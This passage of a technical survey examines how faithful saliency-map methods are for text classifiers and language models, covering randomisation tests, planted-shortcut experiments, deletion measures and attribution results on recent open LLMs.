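where x₀ is the token's embedding and each a and m is the output of one attention or feed-forward layer. Randomising one layer replaces one term. The earlier terms stay the same, and the later ones change only because their inputs have changed. BERT also normalises the sum after each addition, which rescales the earlier terms but doesn't remove them. A layer-by-layer test on a transformer should therefore produce only partial changes in a faithful map.

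The direct path through the sum carries each token's embedding only to its own position. A decoder predicts the next word from the last position, so the last token reaches the output directly, and the others reach it only through attention. If the last token scores highly in both a trained and a random decoder, both maps may be right.

In a BERT classifier with random top layers, the trained encoder corresponds to φ. Even a faithful map would therefore have kept some similarity, so the high overlap that Zafar and colleagues found for the gradient norm is weaker evidence against that method than it seems.

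An experimenter could estimate how much similarity to expect between the maps by masking each token in turn in both models and recording how much the same output changes. If the two lists of changes shared 60% of their top tokens, a similar overlap between the maps would not indicate a fault in the method.

Leftover computation cannot explain some failures, such as the nearly identical maps that positive-only LRP gave for a cat and a dog on a fully trained network. Comparing the maps of two classes needs no random weights, so it avoids another of Binder and colleagues' objections, that nobody uses a half-random network in practice.

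### Two repaired tests

Hedström and colleagues call the parameter randomisation test MPRT, for Model Parameter Randomisation Test, and propose two new versions. Smooth MPRT deals with the noise in the maps:

1. Make 50 copies of the input with a little random noise added to each.
2. Compute a map of every copy with the original network and average the maps.
3. Randomise some layers, compute a map of every copy again and average those maps.
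4. Measure the similarity of the two averages, and repeat as more layers become random.

Applying SmoothGrad to every method before the comparison made the plain gradient and SmoothGrad look considerably worse on ImageNet photographs, because their maps before and after randomisation became more alike. The results for guided backpropagation and the positive-only version of LRP hardly changed.

However, the largest gap in SSIM between any two methods shrank only from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16, and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. If averaging removed most of the noise, noise accounted for only about a tenth of the gap. Averaging also requires 50 times as many maps, and it removes noise that users will see in the maps they get.

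Efficient MPRT drops the comparison between maps and measures whether the scores become more spread out:

1. Sort the scores of the original map into 100 bins by value and find the share pᵢ in each bin.
2. Calculate the entropy, ξ = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, which is higher when the scores are spread more evenly over the bins.
3. Randomise the whole network and calculate the entropy of the new map in the same way.
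4. Divide the rise in entropy by the original entropy.

Suppose, for example, that four bins have shares of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 before randomisation and 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2 afterwards. The entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.33, which gives a score of 0.42. The idea is that a random network's output is less certain, so a faithful map of it should be less orderly.

No method was consistently best across two ImageNet networks and two small networks for digits and clothing. Guided backpropagation now ranked above the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, the reverse of the original result. Maps of random numbers ranked lower than on the original test, as they should, but in some settings they still beat SmoothGrad, GradCAM or epsilon-LRP.

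Entropy doesn't depend on which token has which score. If randomisation moved every highlight to a different word but kept the same set of scores, the entropy would not change, and the method would look insensitive to the weights. Also, the scores of a 19-token sentence can fill at most 19 of the 100 bins, so if nearly every token has its own bin in the original map, the entropy can barely rise. A version for text would need far fewer bins.

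Hedström and colleagues also checked how reliable the tests were. A good test's results should stay stable when the input or the network is disturbed slightly and change when the disturbance is severe. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average reliability scores for the three tests ranged from about 0.52 to 0.74 across 16 combinations of network and explanation methods. Each new version scored higher than the original in 12 of the 16, often by a small margin. These scores measure consistency, so a test could score well and still favour unfaithful maps.

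#### Starting from the bottom

Binder and colleagues suggested randomising from the bottom up, so that the trained lower layers would no longer shape the result. When Hedström and colleagues tried this on the two ImageNet networks, accuracy fell to chance after the first layer, as it had from the top down. But every method's maps changed more than they had from the top down, including those of guided backpropagation and positive-only LRP, which had hardly changed when the top layers were randomised. The gaps between methods also shrank, although their ranking changed only slightly.

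The two orders reveal different faults. Randomising from the bottom up destroys the features that later layers use, so even a method that ignores the choice between classes can pass. Randomising from the top down exposes that fault because it keeps those features and changes how the network uses them. A developer who wants to know why a classifier chose "negative" needs the top-down test more, despite its flaws.

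### A random transformer is not blank

All these tests use a random network as a control, on the assumption that it contains nothing worth explaining, which is doubtful even for images. Adebayo and colleagues point out that an untrained convolutional network's design alone gives it useful representations, and that such a network can remove noise from a photograph after training on that photograph alone. They accept that a map that ignores the weights might still explain something about the network's design, though this would help only with tasks for which the design is enough.

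In *Transformers Are Born Biased*, Li, Tong and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with language models. They fed random sequences of tokens to untrained transformers and recorded which token each model predicted next. With a vocabulary of about 50,000, an even spread would give each token about 0.002% of the predictions. The table shows the share that went to the most frequently predicted token, with a different random seed in each row.

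| Untrained model | Seed | 64 input tokens | 1,024 input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPT-2 | 42 | 2.60% | 5.20% |
| Small GPT-2 | 43 | 3.00% | 6.75% |
| GPT-2 with 1.2 billion weights | 42 | 3.95% | 6.35% |
| GPT-2 with 1.2 billion weights | 43 | 5.20% | 10.20% |
| Small Llama 2 | 42 | 0.06% | 0.07% |
| Small Llama 2 | 43 | 0.09% | 0.07% |

Each seed of the larger GPT-2 was biased towards its own particular token, which stayed the same for every input length tested. The bias was far weaker in the Llama model, so its strength depends heavily on the model's design.

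Li and colleagues trace the effect to two parts of the transformer. The feed-forward layers use functions that treat positive and negative numbers differently, which pushes the vectors of unrelated texts towards a common direction that depends on the random starting weights. Attention averages vectors within each text, which strengthens the effect. Some of this bias remains after training, and they used it to tell apart models that differed only in their starting weights.

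These results do not involve saliency maps, but they matter for anyone who uses an untrained transformer as a control. An untrained model may predict the same token for many different texts, so software that explains the predicted token would explain that same token each time. Such biases are another reason to explain the same output in the trained and untrained models and to use several random seeds. The random weights should also differ from the trained model's initial weights, since otherwise the two models may share a bias unrelated to the task.

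Li and colleagues also found that a token's position affects how strongly attention averages its vector, even before training. They link this to the attention sink, the tendency of trained language models to direct much of their attention to the first token. Saliency maps for a trained model and a random one might therefore both highlight the first token because it actually affects both models' outputs.

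*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, lists a related result for sparse autoencoders, which are used to find understandable features in a model's internal activity. They find apparently meaningful features even in random transformers. The method may produce patterns that aren't in the model, or the random models may really contain some structure. The same two explanations are possible when a saliency map looks sensible for a random model.

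### What follows from a failure or a pass

The basic inference behind the tests is sound. If a method is faithful and two models rely on different parts of an input, their maps of that input should differ. If the maps are the same, either the method is unfaithful for that input or the models rely on the same parts. A failure therefore counts against a method only if the similarity measure could have detected a change, and only to the extent that the experimenter can rule out that the models rely on the same parts.

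If those conditions are met, one clear failure rules out a method for any task that depends on information its maps don't reflect, as Adebayo and colleagues argued. A method that gives the same map for "cat" and "dog" cannot explain why the network predicted "cat", but it might still show which parts of a picture activate the network. A failure on an image network doesn't prove that the method fails on a text model.

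A pass proves less than a failure. Sarpong and Commey describe the tests as necessary but not sufficient, and Yona and Greenfeld suspect that this condition is too weak to separate the existing methods. It is also uncertain which methods have passed. Sarpong and Commey's table lists gradient times input and integrated gradients as passing both tests, but it cites "Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps", which did not classify either method as passing or failing.

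Binder and colleagues conclude that the similarity score should be used only to check whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. Hedström and colleagues found that every method they tried passed this check, including guided backpropagation.

A method can pass even if its highlights are meaningless. For example, a program could seed a random number generator with a model's weights and use the output as saliency scores. Any change to the weights would produce a completely different map, so the method would pass both the parameter test and the label test.

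Randomisation tests would also miss a less artificial fault. Suppose a bug moves every score in a faithful map one word to the right, and the last score to the first word. In "a sometimes tedious film", the score for "tedious" would land on "film". If the bug affects the maps of both the trained and the random model, the cosine similarity, the rank correlation and the overlap of the top words don't change. Reversing the sign of every score in both maps wouldn't change the cosine similarity or the rank correlation either. The tests compare maps only with each other, so they cannot show whether the scores belong to the right words.

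## Which methods find the words a model is known to rely on?

To test whether a saliency map highlights the right words, an experimenter has to know which words the model relies on, and for an ordinary classifier nobody knows this. Bastings and colleagues therefore trained classifiers on data in which they had planted artificial tokens that determine the label, as shortcuts for the model to learn. They then checked which saliency maps ranked those tokens highest.

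### Planting a shortcut

Real shortcuts can involve several words. In a review that contains "3 out of 10", the "3" alone is no sign of a bad film, and the same four tokens scattered over the text would mean nothing either. Bastings and colleagues planted three kinds of shortcut to cover this range:

- **One token.** A text that contains "#0" has label 0, and a text that contains "#1" has label 1.
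- **A token in context.** "#0" or "#1" determines the label only if another special token is also present.
- **An ordered pair.** The text contains both tokens. If "#0" comes first the label is 0, and if "#1" comes first it is 1.

They used short film-review sentences from SST-2, IMDB film reviews about ten times as long, and Wikipedia comments, 9% of which are toxic. To make a planted example, they inserted the special tokens at random positions in a real text and set the label by the rule, regardless of what the text said, so a glowing review could be labelled "negative". The planted examples made each dataset 20% larger. For the two-token shortcuts, they also inserted single special tokens into some ordinary texts without changing the labels, so that one token alone would not indicate the label.

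The models trained with the shortcut did rely on the planted tokens. On new texts that all contained these tokens, the BERT models labelled at least 99.7% correctly and the LSTMs at least 99.8%, and nothing else in the texts predicted the label. Models of the same design trained on the original data got 50% on the same texts, which is what guessing would give.

In some planted examples, the shortcut and the review's real sentiment give the same label, so the model could have used either one. Bastings and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment on texts in which the shortcut contradicts the original label, and the results were very similar.

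### What the maps found

The main score is precision, the share of planted tokens that a map ranks first when there is one, or in the top two when there are two. A map that always finds one of two planted tokens and always misses the other has a precision of 0.5. The table gives the range of precision for BERT across the three datasets. All integrated gradients figures are for maps of the logit.

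| Map of BERT | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | 0.99 | 0.87–0.99 | 0.96–1.00 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.39–0.44 | 0.34–0.46 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.29–0.59 | 0.35–0.58 | 0.31–0.50 |
| Integrated gradients, mask baseline | 0.69–0.99 | 0.50–0.62 | 0.47–0.71 |
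| Integrated gradients, padding baseline | 0.28–0.79 | 0.27–0.47 | 0.14–0.27 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 0.98–1.00 | 0.59–0.88 | 0.71–0.78 |

The gradient norm, the simplest method here, was nearly perfect at finding these words. It took one backward pass, while LIME ran the model 3,000 times and still missed many of the two-token shortcuts. The results of integrated gradients depended heavily on the baseline, and raising the number of steps from 100 to 1,000 made little difference. Explaining the probability instead of the logit usually made the mask-baseline maps worse. For one token in SST-2, their precision fell from 0.71 to 0.48.

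The LSTM reversed the order of the two simplest methods.

| Map of the LSTM | One token | Token in context | Ordered pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.37–1.00 | 0.50–0.54 | 0.51–0.56 |
| Mean of the gradient | 0.25–0.59 | 0.23–0.48 | 0.20–0.60 |
| Gradient times input | 1.00 | 0.35–0.76 | 0.81–0.92 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.99–1.00 | 0.67–0.95 | 0.80–0.95 |
| LIME, 3,000 altered texts | 1.00 | 0.66–0.85 | 0.66–0.85 |
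| Random scores | 0.00–0.06 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.01–0.10 |

When the shortcut was a single token, gradient times input found the planted token every time in the LSTM, but it did worse on harder shortcuts. For a token in context in the long film reviews, its precision was 0.35, and a reader would have had to go 212 tokens down the ranking, on average, to find both planted tokens, compared with 161 for random scores. Tests on single tokens alone would not have revealed this failure.

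The gradient norm's precision on the two-token shortcuts is very close to 0.5, so the method probably found one token nearly every time and missed the other. Bastings and colleagues suggest that BERT's gradients are less noisy than the LSTM's because BERT has residual connections, but they did not test this.

### One gradient, three answers

The first three rows of the BERT table start from the same gradient vectors and differ only in how the software turns each vector's 768 numbers into one score. That step determines whether the method is near-perfect or fails.

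The average ranks suggest what goes wrong. With one planted token in SST-2, gradient times input ranked the token first in 29% of the sentences, and its average rank over all sentences was 17. In the other 71%, the average rank must therefore have been

(17 − 0.29 × 1) / 0.71 ≈ 23.5

These sentences average about 20 tokens before BERT splits rare words and adds its special tokens, so when the token wasn't ranked first, it was usually close to last. Its score was extreme but often had the wrong sign, so ranking tokens by absolute score would probably have found it far more often. BERT's first normalisation layer may be the cause, because it makes the dot product depend more on the position vector than on the word.

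Bastings and colleagues also use the reduction step to explain why an earlier test gave poor results. In *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (2021), Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues added "dragon" to positive SST reviews and "lizard" to negative ones, in 30% of the training examples. The planted word ranked first in only 12.1% of gradient maps and 13.5% of integrated gradients maps of their BERT classifier. Pezeshkpour and colleagues had reduced each token's gradient to a single score by averaging its numbers, which Bastings and colleagues found to be a poor choice for BERT.

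Averaging is probably not the whole explanation, because the averaged gradient still found 41% to 43% of single tokens in the later study's SST-2 test. Another difference is that "dragon" and "lizard" always agreed with the review's real sentiment. The classifier could label those reviews from the other words, so it may not always have relied on the planted word, and some maps that left it out may have been correct. The two checks in the later study remove this uncertainty.

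Pezeshkpour and colleagues also looked at a naturally occurring shortcut, the numerical ratings in IMDB reviews. Inverting the rating, so that 8 became 2, flipped the predicted label in 34% of the test reviews. A number from 1 to 10 was among the five highest-scoring tokens in 64% of the gradient maps and 78% of the integrated gradients maps. It is again hard to say how often such a number should have ranked that high, since in most reviews the rating alone did not decide the label.

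### Shortcuts that nobody suspects

The planted-shortcut results are limited to two small models, English texts and two-way classification, with one training run for each model. The planted tokens were new to the vocabulary and had no other use, so they may stand out more in a gradient map than ordinary words would. The precision score also counts the top one or two places depending on the size of the shortcut, which a developer would not know.

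The most serious limit is that the experimenters knew what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied what happens when the user does not. Their images were X-rays of hands and knees, and photographs of dogs. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to images in one class. They called a model "spurious" if adding this signal to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it did so less than 10% of the time.

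The methods tested were the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation. On tagged hand X-rays, the maps for models known to rely on the tag had a structural similarity of 0.65 to 0.81 to an ideal map that highlights only the tag. A user who already suspects that a model relies on the tag can therefore confirm it by looking at the maps for tagged images of the class associated with the tag. None of the methods reliably revealed when a model relied on the blurred background.

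A user who does not already suspect that a model relies on a particular feature may miss it, because a saliency map scores only what is in the input. Maps of untagged images cannot show that the model relies on the tag in other images. Similarly, a text classifier may depend on "7 out of 10", but no map of a review without a rating will show this.

The other problem is false alarms. The normal models did not rely on the tag, yet their maps of tagged images resembled a map that highlights only the tag. For the plain gradient on dog photographs, the similarity was 0.76 for the normal model and 0.71 for the spurious one. The measure is crude because most of the tag-only map is blank, but on these figures the gradient maps did not distinguish the spurious model from the normal one.

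Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people to rate, from 1 to 5, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Among those who didn't know about the planted signals, the median rating for the spurious model was 4 without explanations and 3 with SmoothGrad maps. The maps made people more cautious but did not lead them to reject the model. Among people the experimenters had warned, the median with SmoothGrad maps was also 3, and the maps made no statistically significant difference. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), by contrast, argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unsuspected shortcuts.

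Some evidence from text is encouraging. When Pezeshkpour and colleagues added up token scores over many tweets that a toxicity classifier had misclassified, the highest totals included the full stop, the colon, "@" and "the". Replacing one of these with the mask token flipped the predicted label in 10% to 13% of the tweets, compared with 1.8% for a random token. Punctuation and "the" have nothing to do with toxicity, so the totals revealed a fault that nobody had planted. It could easily have been missed in a single map, where one highlighted full stop looks like noise.

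They also ran a small study in which nine graduate students looked for words that the experimenters had planted in film reviews. The students knew that something had been planted but not what. They identified 31.6% of the planted words with integrated gradients maps and 47.0% with a method that finds influential training examples and highlights words in them.

### Deleting the highlighted words

Planted shortcuts require training a special model. For a model already in use, the usual substitute is a deletion test. The ERASER benchmark, which DeYoung and colleagues published in 2020, uses a pair of measures. Let p(x) be the probability that the model gives its original label for the text x, and let r be the highest-scoring tokens, such as the top 10%:

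comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)

sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)

Suppose a classifier gives "a sometimes tedious film" a 0.88 probability of being negative, and a saliency map ranks "tedious" as the most important word. Removing "tedious" lowers the probability to 0.40, a drop of 0.48, which is the comprehensiveness. Keeping only "tedious" lowers it to 0.85, a drop of 0.03, which is the sufficiency. A faithful map should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, low sufficiency. Experimenters usually average each measure over several shares of top-ranked words, because no single share is the right one to test.

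An ordered pair of tokens shows why comprehensiveness and sufficiency are both necessary. Suppose a review praises a film but contains a planted pair that makes the model answer "negative" with a probability of 0.99. Deleting either token breaks the pair, so the model should rely on the praise instead and the probability of "negative" should fall sharply. A map that finds only one token therefore gets the same high comprehensiveness as a map that finds both. Sufficiency distinguishes the two maps because one planted token alone does not produce the answer.

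Repeated evidence, as in "a tedious, boring film", causes the opposite error: a map that correctly puts "tedious" first can still have low comprehensiveness.

#### Texts with holes

The main objection to deletion tests is the same as for removal methods. A text with missing words is unlike the training data, so the model's output may change only because the input is unusual.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2023), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, show that this is a problem even for RoBERTa, a relative of BERT that was first trained to fill in masked words. That training masked only about 15% of the tokens, whereas a deletion test may mask all of them, and further training on a task with no masks can undo what the model learned about the mask token. When they masked every token, leaving only the text's length as a clue, the ordinarily trained models did worse than if they had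 always chosen the most common label. Bastings and colleagues saw a related effect with LIME, which usually found more planted tokens in BERT when it replaced words with the unknown token than with the mask token. They suspect this is because their task training had included the unknown token but not the mask token.

One remedy is to delete the highlighted words from the training data as well and train a new model on what is left. If the new model does badly, the deleted words must have carried information, and strangeness is no longer an excuse. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar list several faults in this approach:

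- It requires a new model for every method and every share of deleted words.
- The test measures the new model, which may rely on different words from the one in use.
- If "boring" remains after "tedious" is gone, the new model can learn to use it, which makes a correct map look wrong.
- The deletions can leak the answer. A map computed for the correct label may leave holes in a pattern that reveals the label.

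#### Training the model on masked text

Their own remedy is to get the model used to masked tokens as it learns the task. They trained RoBERTa with half of each batch left intact. For each text in the other half, they picked a masking rate at random between 0% and 100% and masked that share of the tokens. Across 16 datasets, this did not hurt performance on unmasked texts, although training took up to about twice as many passes through the data.

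A statistical test compared the model's internal activations for a masked text with those for held-out data. Texts masked in the order given by a saliency map consistently passed as familiar only if the model had been trained on masked text. Passing means only that the test found no difference, which does not prove that the text is familiar to the model.

With such a model, they masked the highest-scoring 10% of tokens, computed a new map of the remaining tokens, masked the next 10% and so on. Recomputing the map accounts for repeated evidence, because "boring" can rise to the top once "tedious" is masked. The table shows how many percentage points lower performance was than with random masking, averaged over all shares of masked tokens. bAbI-2 is an artificial question-answering dataset. "Unsigned" means the ranking ignores whether a score is positive or negative.

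| Map | SST-2 | bAbI-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 12.2 | 28.5 |
| Gradient times input, signed | −3.7 | 19.7 |
| Gradient times input, unsigned | 7.1 | 27.3 |
| Integrated gradients, signed | 31.8 | 40.3 |
| Integrated gradients, unsigned | 13.7 | 29.1 |
| Masking one token at a time, signed | 51.6 | 40.2 |
| Masking one token at a time, unsigned | 16.6 | 28.5 |

On SST-2, signed gradient times input did worse than random masking, but ignoring the sign made it better than random. This fits the planted-shortcut results, where the dot product seemed to give the right token an extreme score with an unreliable sign.

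The other methods had an advantage because their scores are signed. A signed ranking removes the words that support the correct label first and leaves those that oppose it, which can push the model to the opposite answer. The gradient norm has no sign and cannot separate these two groups of words, so the comparison is not entirely fair. Masking tokens one at a time unsurprisingly does well on a test that consists of masking tokens. In an earlier comparison by Atanasova and colleagues, without this kind of training, the gradient norm beat LIME on short texts. Training that made the masks familiar may have changed the order of the methods, but the two comparisons also used different models and methods.

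The remedy applies only to models trained this way, so it cannot be used to tell whether a map of an ordinary BERT classifier is faithful. Developers could, however, train a model this way before they release it. Madsen and colleagues later built the idea into a language model with 8 billion weights, described in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. The model is trained to restore masked tokens, so a text with missing words is a normal input for it.

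### When grammar supplies the answer

Grammar can stand in for a planted shortcut. After "the consultant that loves the parents", the next verb should be singular because "consultant" is singular, whatever the number of "parents". In addition to their stability tests, Ding and Koehn used such sentences to check whether saliency maps of language models point to the right noun. They replaced each model's final layer with one that chooses only between "singular" and "plural", or between "masculine" and "feminine" for sentences about people. A map passed if its highest-scoring noun matched the model's choice, right or wrong. Reducing gradients with the dot product, they got these pass rates on two sets of artificial sentences, where guessing would give 0.50:

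| Model and map | Verb number | Pronoun gender |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, plain gradient | 0.72 | 0.78 |
| Transformer, SmoothGrad | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Transformer, integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| LSTM, plain gradient | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| LSTM, SmoothGrad | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, integrated gradients | 0.89 | 0.88 |

SmoothGrad did best in every column, and the plain gradient did worse than guessing on the LSTM. In a preliminary study, Ding and Koehn also found the gradient norm much worse than the dot product, while Bastings and colleagues found the reverse for BERT.

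The two results may conflict less than they seem to, because the tests measure different things. The planted-shortcut test only requires a method to find the tokens that matter, which the norm does well. In the grammar test, both nouns may matter, since "parents" favours a plural verb and "consultant" favours a singular one. Only a signed score can show which noun supports the model's choice. This explanation is only partial, because the models also differ.

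Grammar determines which noun the model should use, but the model may use a different one. Ding and Koehn describe a small transformer that correctly predicted a singular verb, while all three maps pointed to a singular noun that wasn't the verb's subject. The maps may have been wrong, or the model may have got the right answer from the wrong word. With planted shortcuts, the two accuracy checks rule out the second possibility.

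### What completeness cannot guarantee

Integrated gradients is popular partly because of its mathematical properties, above all completeness, which means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline to the input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that a method can have such properties and still be unreliable for some of the questions people use it to answer.

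Take three models with a single input x, all explained at x = 2 with a baseline of 0:

- Model A is x/2, which rises steadily from 0 to 1.
- Model B is x up to x = 1.5 and 3 − x after that, so it rises to 1.5 and then falls back to 1.
- Model C is 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises to 1 and then stays flat.

All three outputs are 0 at the baseline and 1 at the input. Because x is the only variable, any method that satisfies completeness must give it a score of 1 in all three cases. Yet a small increase in x raises A's output, lowers B's and leaves C's unchanged, so a reader cannot tell from the score alone which will happen.

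The general theorem covers methods that are both complete and linear. A method is linear here if, when a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input gets the score it would have had alone. Integrated gradients and SHAP, a family of methods that includes KernelSHAP, have both properties. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any score and any behaviour near the input, some model has both. A user who tries to use the score to tell apart two behaviours, such as "rising" and "falling", therefore has a worst-case guarantee no better than random guessing. The theorem requires that the family of possible models be rich enough to bend a few times, as neural networks are, and that the baseline lie outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about.

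The theorem doesn't apply to the plain gradient, because the gradient isn't complete. For the three models the gradient is 0.5, −1 and 0. These values correctly predict the effect of a small enough change, but not necessarily of a larger one. In model C, for example, the gradient misses the effect of lowering x to 0 because of saturation.

Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on five tabular and three image datasets, because a worst case may not be typical. They tested whether the scores predicted the effect of changing a feature by up to a tenth of its range. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

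None of these experiments used text, and the theorem fits text imperfectly. Readers usually want to know what would happen without a word. If a mask token represents the missing word and is also the baseline, removing the word changes it to its baseline value, and the second condition fails. The planted-shortcut results also show that a complete method can do far better than guessing on a particular trained model. On the LSTM, integrated gradients with a zero baseline had a precision of at least 0.67. The theorem implies that completeness and linearity alone cannot guarantee such results, so users have to test the method on their own model.

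*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion using simpler functions. It shows that scores for single features fail even when the model contains just one group of features that belong together, and proposes scoring whole groups instead. An ordered pair of tokens is such a group, since neither token determines the label alone.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and answering it by running the model on many changed inputs. Their method for continuous features has a guarantee but can be slow. If a model reacts to small changes in ten pixels of a watermark, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect the reaction more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. A question about one word can take far fewer runs. To test whether "tedious" decides the label, someone can replace it with twenty other adjectives and run the classifier twenty times, although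 the answer covers only those adjectives in that sentence.

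## How do gradient maps fare on today's large language models?

Most of the models in the earlier tests read a text and chose between a few labels. A large language model (LLM) reads a prompt and writes an answer one token at a time, choosing each token from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. Gradients can explain each of these choices, but computing them requires the model's weights. Researchers outside the leading laboratories therefore test gradient maps on openly available models, and most of the results below come from models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights.

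### One answer, many predictions

Each token in a model's answer has its own logit and therefore its own map, so explaining a 200-token answer one token at a time takes 200 backward passes, or 10,000 for integrated gradients with 50 steps. Explaining the log-probability of the whole answer takes less computation. That log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities, so one backward pass gives the sum of their gradients. However, a prompt word that made one answer token more likely and another less likely may then get a score near zero.

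A harder problem is that each token the model writes becomes part of its input for the next one. Suppose the prompt is "Ann has 3 boxes of 4 pens and gives away 5 pens" and the model writes "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 5 = 7". The map for "7" may give high scores to "12" and "5" and almost nothing to "3" and "4", although "12" came from them. The gradient doesn't pass back through the choice of "12" to the prompt, because the model picked "12" as a whole token and a tiny change to the embedding of "3" would not have changed the pick. A map that shows only the prompt would leave out most of the reason for the answer.

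### Why this token and not that one

In 2022, Yin and Neubig proposed contrastive maps to explain why a language model preferred one token to a chosen alternative. Like the maps of Arras and colleagues, these explain the difference between two logits, such as those of "are" and "is" after "The keys on the table".

Subtracting the gradients before taking their norm gives a different result from subtracting their norms. Suppose that at "keys" the gradient of the "are" logit is (3, 1) and that of the "is" logit is (1, 3). Both have a norm of 3.16, so subtracting the norms gives 0, as if "keys" had no bearing on the choice. Subtracting the vectors first gives (2, −2), which has a norm of 2.83. At "on", both gradients might be (2, 1), so the difference is zero, which is correct for a word that favours neither verb. With gradient times input, the order makes no difference because the dot product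 is linear.

A contrastive map needs a sensible alternative to compare against. One is easy to choose when a prompt asks for "positive" or "negative", but much harder to choose in the middle of a free-form answer, where hundreds of continuations may be reasonable. The map also explains only one position in the text. To find out why the model wrote one sentence and not another, a user could take the difference between the log-probabilities of the two complete sentences, but the result would again add up many separate choices.

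### Tracing an answer back to the prompt

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, address the problem of "12" and "7" with a method called CAGE. It applies any existing way of scoring inputs to every step of the answer, counting the earlier steps as inputs. It then sets negative scores to zero and rescales the rest so that each step's scores add up to 1. This gives a table A, in which each entry is the share of one step that comes from one earlier piece of text.

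In the pens example, suppose "12" gets half its score from "3" and half from "4", while "7" gets 0.6 from "12", 0.3 from "5" and 0.1 from "3". A map of direct influence alone gives "3", "4" and "5" scores of 0.1, 0 and 0.3. CAGE passes the 0.6 on to the sources of "12":

- "3" gets 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.4.
- "4" gets 0 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.
- "5" keeps its 0.3.

For a longer answer, the same calculation adds up every route from the prompt to the explained step:

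A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

Here I is the identity matrix. The sum has an end because influence only runs forwards in the text.

To limit computation, Walker and Ewetz scored whole sentences. They tested CAGE on arithmetic word problems with the words "Unrelated sentence." inserted as a distraction. A good map should spread its score over the original sentences, so they counted an original sentence as covered if its share was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. The table gives the average proportion of original sentences covered for integrated gradients and for a method that replaces each sentence in turn and measures the change.

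| Model | Integrated gradients, direct | Integrated gradients, CAGE | Replacement, direct | Replacement, CAGE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | 0.551 | 0.635 | 0.237 | 0.420 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.160 | 0.151 | 0.262 | 0.437 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.382 | 0.414 | 0.191 | 0.442 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.582 | 0.580 | 0.230 | 0.425 |

CAGE raised coverage by an average of 40% across five scoring methods, but by an average of only about 4% for integrated gradients, where coverage fell slightly on both of the larger models. Integrated gradients also covered very few of the sentences on Llama 3 8B, with or without CAGE.

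In deletion tests on three datasets, CAGE improved on direct maps in all 80 comparisons. For Llama 3 8B on multi-step reasoning questions, it lowered the area under the deletion curve for integrated gradients from 0.474 to 0.412, where lower is better. The replacement method scored 0.341 even without CAGE, but it had an advantage because both it and the test replaced sentences with end-of-text tokens.

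Walker and Ewetz drop negative scores because carrying them through many steps makes the totals unstable, and they cite guided backpropagation as a precedent. It is a weak precedent because guided backpropagation hardly reflects which class a network chose. Sixt and colleagues traced similar failures to long products of non-negative matrices, and CAGE also multiplies non-negative shares. The maps of two late sentences in a long answer might therefore become too similar. Comparing such maps would show whether this happens.

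### Do the maps beat random words?

The tests of CAGE compared methods with each other, so they do not show whether the maps were better than chance. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, made that comparison for seven language models, from GPT-2 to versions of Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. They kept the highest-scoring 20% of a text's tokens, removed the rest, and calculated how much of the prediction survived:

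(s(kept tokens) − s(empty text)) / (s(full text) − s(empty text))

Here s is the model's score for its original answer. If a model gives "a sometimes tedious film" a score of 0.88 for "negative", "tedious" alone 0.85 and an empty text 0.50, the result is 0.35/0.38, or 0.92. They repeated this with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The win rate is the share of random sets that the map's tokens beat, so a useless map should win about half the time. (It should win slightly less often on very short texts, because a tie counts as a loss.)

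The table gives the win rates of gradient maps in per cent, on 500 texts from each of four English datasets.

| Model | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Sentence pairs | News topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 56 | 43 | 30 | 49 |
| LFM2 | 42 | 54 | 45 | 49.6 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42 | 69 | 84 | 44 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46 | 47 | 97 | 42 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 55 | 91 | 54 | 55 |
| Mistral 7B | 47 | 78 | 51 | 61 |
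| DeepSeek 7B | 41 | 70 | 55 | 39 |

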